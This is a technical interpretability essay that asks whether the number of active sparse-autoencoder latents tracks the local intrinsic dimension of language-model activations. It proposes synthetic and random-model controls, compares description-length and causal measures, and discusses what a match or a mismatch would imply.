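If the correlation is near zero, we need to know whether the procedure could have detected a real one. We can test this with synthetic activations because we choose their supports and dimensions. The sum-of-features model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* is a good starting point for generating them.

If the features occur independently, however, nearest neighbours almost never share a support. With 500 features and 5 present at a time, there are about 255 billion possible supports, so almost none of a million activations will share one. The local dimension around a token is then not the sum of its features' dimensions. To know the true local dimension, we can choose 200 supports in advance and draw 5,000 activations for each.

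In one version of the synthetic data, feature strengths can vary independently, so dimension rises with the number of active features. In another, some features can have constant strength, so the count varies while the dimension stays the same. The procedure should find a strong correlation in the first version and almost none in the second. Comparing the estimated dimensions with both the true count and the SAE's count then separates the dimension estimator's errors from the SAE's.

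The SAE's average L0 needs to match the true average in at least one run, because setting it even slightly too low can mix features. In a smaller toy example from *Sparse but Wrong*, with 2 features present on average, an SAE with an average L0 of 1.8 mixed features even though training started from the correct solution.

An autoencoder called VAEase can provide a second count of active latents. Its encoder gives each latent a noise level between 0 and 1, and its decoder multiplies the latent by 1 minus that level, which switches off the noisy ones. The decoder is a general network rather than a weighted sum, so it can follow curved surfaces. Lu and colleagues prove that VAEase's best possible solutions recover the structure of data spread over several low-dimensional surfaces, with a different set of active latents for each. If the VAEase count follows the estimated dimension on curved synthetic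 data and the SAE's count doesn't, the SAE's mismatch is probably due to its flat directions.

### Checks on real activations

The earlier comparison of the local dimensions of $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ can also include the error $x - \hat{x}$, with a separate point cloud for each. Correlating the number of active latents with all three dimensions shows which part of the activation that number describes. The dimensions of $\hat{x}$ and the error need not add up to that of $x$, because the error isn't independent of the activation. Engels and colleagues used a linear map from the activation to predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE.

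JumpReLU SAEs complicate this check because a latent's strength jumps from zero to its threshold. For example, if the threshold is 2 and the decoder direction has length 1, two almost identical activations on either side of the threshold have reconstructions about 2 apart. These jumps distort the nearest-neighbour distances, so repeating the estimate with a ReLU SAE is worthwhile.

Measuring the overlap between a token's support and its neighbours' supports tests the main condition of the rank argument. A simple measure is the number of latents active on both tokens divided by the number active on either. Two tokens with 50 active latents each, 40 of them in common, have an overlap of $40/60$, or 0.67. Random pairs of tokens provide the baseline, because dense latents are active on most tokens and create some overlap even between unrelated ones. If the rank argument explains the correlation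 between latent count and local dimension, the correlation should be stronger where overlap is high.

Running the comparison on a randomly initialised model shows how much of the correlation arises without learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built four controls from Pythia models. The first has random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The second keeps the trained embeddings but randomises everything else. The third is the model before its first training step. The fourth is the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise, so that a word no longer has a consistent vector.

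When another language model tried to explain the latents, SAEs trained on the three randomised models often scored about as well as SAEs trained on the trained model. Plausible latents therefore don't prove that the underlying model has learned anything, and a plausible correlation may not either. However, the latents became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers only in the trained models. A correlation in a randomised model would therefore probably reflect token identity and disappear among occurrences of the same word.

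The version with trained embeddings is the most informative for this test because it keeps the geometry of the vocabulary and removes only the learned processing of context. Heap and colleagues' SAEs are unsuitable because they are TopK SAEs with exactly 32 active latents per token. The comparison needs new BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs for both the trained and the random model. Surprisal should come from the trained model in both cases because a random model's predictions are meaningless.

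### Outcomes for and against tracking

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Positive correlation within words, documents and position bands, at several values of $k$ and across seeds | For tracking |
| As above, and stronger where neighbours share more of the support | For tracking, and for the rank argument as its explanation |
| Positive across all tokens, but near zero among occurrences of the same word | Against tracking by occurrence; the measures agree only about words |
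| Positive on raw activations, but near zero after rescaling | Against; length explains it |
| Positive, but equally strong in the random model with trained embeddings | Against a link that depends on learned processing of context |
| Positive for $\hat{x}$, but near zero for $x$ | For tracking of the reconstruction only |
| Positive with one SAE, but not with another seed or width | Against; the link belongs to one SAE |
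| Near zero, with both reliabilities above 0.5 and a strong correlation on suitable synthetic data | Against |
| Near zero, with low reliability or no correlation on suitable synthetic data | Neither; the test could not have detected a link |

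## What a mismatch would say about the active count as a measure of complexity

A weak correlation between the active count and the local dimension could have four explanations. The dimension estimates could be wrong. The count could reflect the SAE's training more than the activation. Both numbers could be right but measure different things. Or "complexity" could cover so many properties that no single number can measure it.

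### How to tell the explanations apart

If the mismatch comes from wrong dimension estimates, the estimator should also be wrong on synthetic activations of known dimension, and active counts from different SAEs would still agree with one another. Similar estimates from two halves of the point cloud are not enough to rule out this error, since both can share the same bias.

If the count is an artefact of training, the dimension estimates should pass their tests, but a retrained SAE should give high counts to different tokens. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It compares dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M from different random seeds, with about 32 active latents per token. On one of its consistency scores, where identical dictionaries would get 1, ReLU SAEs scored 0.82, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs 0.78, and Matryoshka SAEs 0.67. Two different dictionaries can still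 give a token the same count, so settling the matter requires measuring the token-by-token correlation between their counts.

Retraining with a new seed also won't reveal an artefact that all SAEs share. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. SAE latents divide the orientations of a curve into narrow ranges, with one latent for each. Fel and colleagues instead used *blocks*, groups of directions that switch on and off together, and a single block covered every orientation. They conclude that the many latents are an artefact of the method and not a property of the network. It is therefore worth comparing the active count across SAE types and with the number of active blocks, as well as across seeds.

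If the active count and local dimension measure different things, both will pass their tests but won't correlate with each other. Local dimension should instead correlate with the number of independent directions in which the reconstructions of a token's neighbours differ.

The argument that there is no single measure of complexity would be strongest if each version of a measure were repeatable but different versions ranked tokens differently. For example, dimension estimates at $k = 20$ might agree between two halves of the cloud, as might estimates at $k = 200$, while the estimates at $k = 20$ and $k = 200$ rank tokens differently. The same could happen with counts from a narrow and a wide dictionary.

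A mismatch in real data may well have several causes, and the noise formula from the previous section helps to separate them. If both measures have a reliability of 0.7, random error can reduce a perfect correlation only to 0.7, so an observed correlation of 0.1 would need another explanation.

### Naming a point and moving it

The active count is the number of dictionary entries needed to describe a point, and the local dimension is the number of independent directions in which the point can move. We can compare the two using description length, the number of bits needed to transmit something.

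Suppose that a sender and a receiver share an SAE with 16,384 latents, and the sender wants to transmit one token's activation. The sender first has to say which latents are active. Choosing $k$ latents out of 16,384 takes

$$\log_2\binom{16384}{k}$$

bits, which is about 401 for 40 latents and 725 for 80. This cost is the same whatever the local dimension.

The sender then has to give the activation's position among all those with the same support. If they fill a patch of dimension $m$ and width $w$, locating a point to within $\delta$ takes about $m \log_2(w/\delta)$ bits, provided that the receiver already knows the shape of the patch. The total is roughly

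$$\log_2\binom{16384}{k} + m\,\log_2\frac{w}{\delta}$$

The count determines the first term. The dimension determines how fast the second term grows, because the message gets $m$ bits longer each time the sender halves the permitted error.

The rank argument compared a token with 40 active latents and a local dimension of 11 to one with 20 active latents and a local dimension of 15. At 5 bits per direction, the first takes $401 + 55 = 456$ bits to describe and the second takes $219 + 75 = 294$, so the token with the lower dimension has the longer description. The order would reverse only above about 45 bits per direction, far more precision than anyone needs. At realistic precision, description length mostly follows the active count.

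Fel and colleagues split the description similarly, into the choice of active blocks, the position within them, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Choosing blocks takes far fewer bits than choosing separate latents. Naming 10 of 4,096 blocks, each with four directions, takes about 98 bits, while naming 40 of 16,384 separate latents takes about 401, although both use 40 numbers.

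On activations from DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When each block could use 16 dimensions, it used about three on average. On synthetic sums of known shapes, each block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of its shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

If language models are similar, the active count combines how many features are present with how many dimensions each one has, and a block method can separate the two. A useful extra test would add up the dimensions of a token's active blocks and compare the sum with the token's local dimension. One of the three block methods uses a threshold, so its number of active blocks can vary between tokens.

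### When a lower count means a longer description

Description length gives the count a clear meaning, but the two can diverge. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue for choosing SAEs by description length instead of sparsity. For a token with $L_0$ active latents from a dictionary of $D$, they give the approximate upper bound

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an average of 65 active, and 7 bits per strength needs at most 1,405 bits per token. The bound includes the cost of listing the latents in a particular order, which the receiver doesn't need. Without it, the total is about 1,100 bits. Sending all 768 components of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits, though that comparison flatters the SAE, which reconstructs only 93% of the variance.

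An active count of 1, the lowest possible, can require a longer description than a count of 65. If a dictionary had a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, every activation would have an active count of 1, but identifying the entry would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Their point still holds, because the corrected figure exceeds the 1,405 bits for a count of 65.

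The same pattern appeared in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. An intermediate number of active latents gave the shortest description, and those latents resembled pen strokes. SAEs with fewer active latents needed a wider dictionary, and their latents looked like whole memorised digits, while the latents in SAEs with more active looked like small fragments.

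As a smaller example, suppose that features A and B each occur independently on half of all tokens. An SAE with one latent for each feature has an average count of 1, and its description takes 2 bits per token. Another SAE could have separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Its average count is 0.75, but its description takes 2.43 bits per token if each latent is coded separately. A token with both features has a count of 2 in the first SAE and 1 in the second, although its activation is the same.

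Within a single SAE, the bound above is proportional to the count, because every latent costs the same. But a good code gives shorter names to common latents. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, independently of the others, then naming the support $S$ takes

$$\text{constant} + \sum_{i \in S}\log_2\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

bits. The constant is the cost of a token with no active latents. A latent that is active on one token in ten adds 3.2 bits, and one that is active on one token in a thousand adds 10. Twenty of the rare latents therefore add about 199 bits, while forty of the common ones add only 127. Latents that tend to occur together cost less than the formula implies, but it is easy to compute and worth recording beside the raw count. If it correlates with local dimension when the raw count does not, the problem is that the count treats common and rare latents alike.

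Even researchers who treat SAEs as compressors disagree on how to measure complexity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses the number of active latents, while *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses their total strength. A token whose active latents have strengths 3.0, 1.2 and 0.1 is more complex than a token with a single active latent of strength 6.0 by the first measure (3 latents versus 1), but less complex by the second (4.3 versus 6.0).

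### Counting the latents that affect the output

Another candidate measure counts only the latents that affect the model's output. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents and similar average L0. To estimate each latent's effect, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of a measure of change in the model's output, then averaged the absolute value over 200 texts. They called a latent causally active if its average exceeded a fixed threshold.

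As the dictionary became 64 times wider, the number of latents active on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number of causally active latents grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka conclude that wider dictionaries mostly add latents with little influence on the output.

That conclusion depends on the threshold. Sarkar and Deka set it so that exactly 2% of the latents in the narrowest SAE would pass. When they lowered it to a tenth of that value, the causal count grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number of active latents, and the result failed the robustness test they had set in advance. At 0.3 times the original threshold, the count grew 12.3-fold. An appendix reports growth between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They also report a measure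 that needs no threshold, the participation ratio of the effects, which stayed at about 280 at every width.

Averaging over all text creates a further problem. When the average L0 is fixed and the dictionary is 64 times wider, a typical latent is active about one sixty-fourth as often, so its average effect falls even if it matters just as much whenever it is active. The study therefore doesn't show that a smaller share of each token's active latents affects the output in wider SAEs. It also counts latents over a whole dictionary, and a token's causal count could behave differently.

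The same method could give a causal count for each token by applying the threshold to the effects on that token. This count would be a sensible addition to the comparison because a latent can be active and constant among a token's neighbours but still change the prediction. However, small changes to an activation hardly alter a prediction that is almost certain, so the causal count will probably rise with the entropy of the prediction and would need the same entropy controls as the other measures.

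### Two measures of dimension that move in opposite directions

Two reasonable measures of dimension can also disagree with each other about whether the same activations became simpler or more complex.

In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured effective rank and TwoNN dimension in two speech recognisers, which they identify by output method (CTC and RNN-T). They took the measurements at layer 15 and at the final layer, one or two layers later. The table gives their results for clean and reverberant recordings.

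| Recogniser and audio | Effective rank, layer 15 | Effective rank, final layer | TwoNN, layer 15 | TwoNN, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, clean | 186 | 137 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| CTC, reverberation | 145 | 90 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| RNN-T, clean | 246 | 200 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| RNN-T, reverberation | 165 | 93 | 11.1 | 11.9 |

Effective rank fell and TwoNN rose in all 14 combinations of recogniser and audio condition. Within layer 15, reverberation also goes with a lower effective rank but a higher TwoNN dimension.

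Sayed and colleagues explain that the variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions while the point cloud keeps its intrinsic dimension. For example, stretching a square sheet of points to ten times its length lowers its effective rank, by their formula, from 2 to about 1.06, but the sheet is still two-dimensional. TwoNN therefore need not fall with effective rank, but this doesn't explain why it rose by more than a third for clean audio in the CTC model.

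Intrinsic and linear dimension can also move in opposite directions in language models. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated sentences from a template with 12 slots and took the activation at the last token. They chose the 12 words independently in some datasets and in fixed groups in others, which left as few as three independent choices. More independent choices raised both the TwoNN dimension and the number of linear directions needed for 99% of the variance. But shuffling the words lowered the TwoNN dimension and raised the number of linear directions.

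Lee and colleagues also compressed each version of the data with gzip, a file-compression program, and compared the file sizes with the linear dimension and the TwoNN estimate. File size had a rank correlation of 1.0 with the linear dimension in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, but its correlation with TwoNN was −0.36 in Llama-3-8B and 0.00 in Mistral 7B. Most of the Pythia models gave similar results, although in Pythia-160M the correlation with the linear dimension was −0.50. They suggest that the linear dimension reflects the surface variety of the text and TwoNN reflects variation in meaning.

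If the active count mainly measures description length, it may behave like gzip file size and follow linear dimension more closely than local dimension. This is speculative, since gzip compresses the text and an SAE compresses activations, and these correlations compare whole datasets. But it is easy to test by computing a participation ratio for each token's neighbourhood alongside the Levina–Bickel estimate. If the active count followed the participation ratio but not the Levina–Bickel estimate, that would be good evidence that the count and the Levina–Bickel estimate both work and describe different properties.

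### What follows for sparsity budgets and for flagging unusual inputs

The explanations have different consequences for the two main uses of a variable count.

| Explanation of the mismatch | Budgets that vary by input | Flagging unusual inputs by their count |
|---|---|---|
| The dimension estimates are wrong | No evidence for or against them | Unaffected |
| The count is an artefact of training | A learned budget may not carry over to another SAE | Flags may change when the SAE does |
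| The two measure different things | Still useful, but local dimension is the wrong target | Still useful; dimension may catch other inputs |
| No single measure of complexity exists | The right budget depends on its purpose | Each use needs its own test |

If both measures are sound, setting a token's budget equal to its local dimension would be a mistake. The token with 40 active latents and 11 dimensions would have a budget of 11, so the SAE would have to drop most of the 25 latents that are constant among its neighbours. Those latents may represent what the whole neighbourhood has in common, such as being in French, and the reconstruction would be much less accurate without them.

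A mismatch would undermine Stępień and colleagues' rationale for SoftSAE more than the method itself. Using more latents where they reduce reconstruction error can be worthwhile even if the counts are unrelated to intrinsic dimension. Description length and reconstruction error would then be better standards for judging the method.

Suresh and colleagues, who used the active count in their work on typos and jailbreaks, offer the best defence of using it to flag unusual inputs. They treat the count as an approximation to the minimum description length of an input, not as a dimension. They accept that SAEs with different seeds learn different latents, but argue that the latents together span the same subspace, so the count does not depend on any one latent being the "true" one. They also report that their SAE-based measures are stable across seeds.

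This is a good reply to the objection that the count fails to match local dimension, because a description length need not match it. The argument about subspaces is weaker. Suppose one SAE has the decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another has $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both pairs span the plane, but the activation $(1, 0)$ has one active latent in the first SAE and two in the second, while $(1, 1)$ has two in the first and one in the second. Two SAEs whose decoder directions span the same subspace can therefore rank the same activations in opposite orders, and stable averages would not reveal this.

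Practical evidence also supports Suresh and colleagues' energy score, which combines reconstruction error with the strengths of the active latents. They sorted stories with typos into tenths by energy score and fine-tuned a separate copy of their small GPT-2 model on each tenth. Fine-tuning on stories above the 70th percentile led to a final loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest tenth. Choosing training examples by energy score also worked better than choosing them by entropy or Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average relative to the spread of the data.

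The energy score multiplies each latent's strength by the same factor that determines the code length for naming that latent. Its success is therefore better evidence for a measure that accounts for rarity and error than for the raw count. Testing whether the count can flag unusual inputs requires separating its effect from those of reconstruction error and the code length for naming the set of active latents. Whether the count correlates with local dimension does not affect how many unusual inputs it catches.

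### What a strong match would prove

A strong correlation that survived the controls would show that the count carries information about the geometry around an activation. It would support the reasoning behind SoftSAE, at least for the model and layer tested. It would also be convenient, since computing a count takes one pass through an encoder, while estimating a local dimension means searching perhaps a million activations.

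A high rank correlation would not show that the two numbers are equal, because it depends only on their order. It also would not show that each latent corresponds to one of the directions in which the activation can vary, or that the latents are the features the language model uses. An SAE could mix several features into each latent and still have more active latents wherever the activations vary in more ways.

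Even a strong correlation would leave much uncertainty about individual tokens. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, they would rank a random pair of tokens in the same order about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That would be enough to compare large groups of tokens, but not to conclude that a particular comma is simpler than a particular technical term.

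A match would also leave open whether the language model uses the complexity that both numbers measure. An activation can vary in many directions that hardly affect the output, and an SAE can have latents for all of them. Testing this would require an intervention, such as removing some of a token's active latents and checking whether the prediction changes more when the removed latents are the ones that vary among the token's neighbours.
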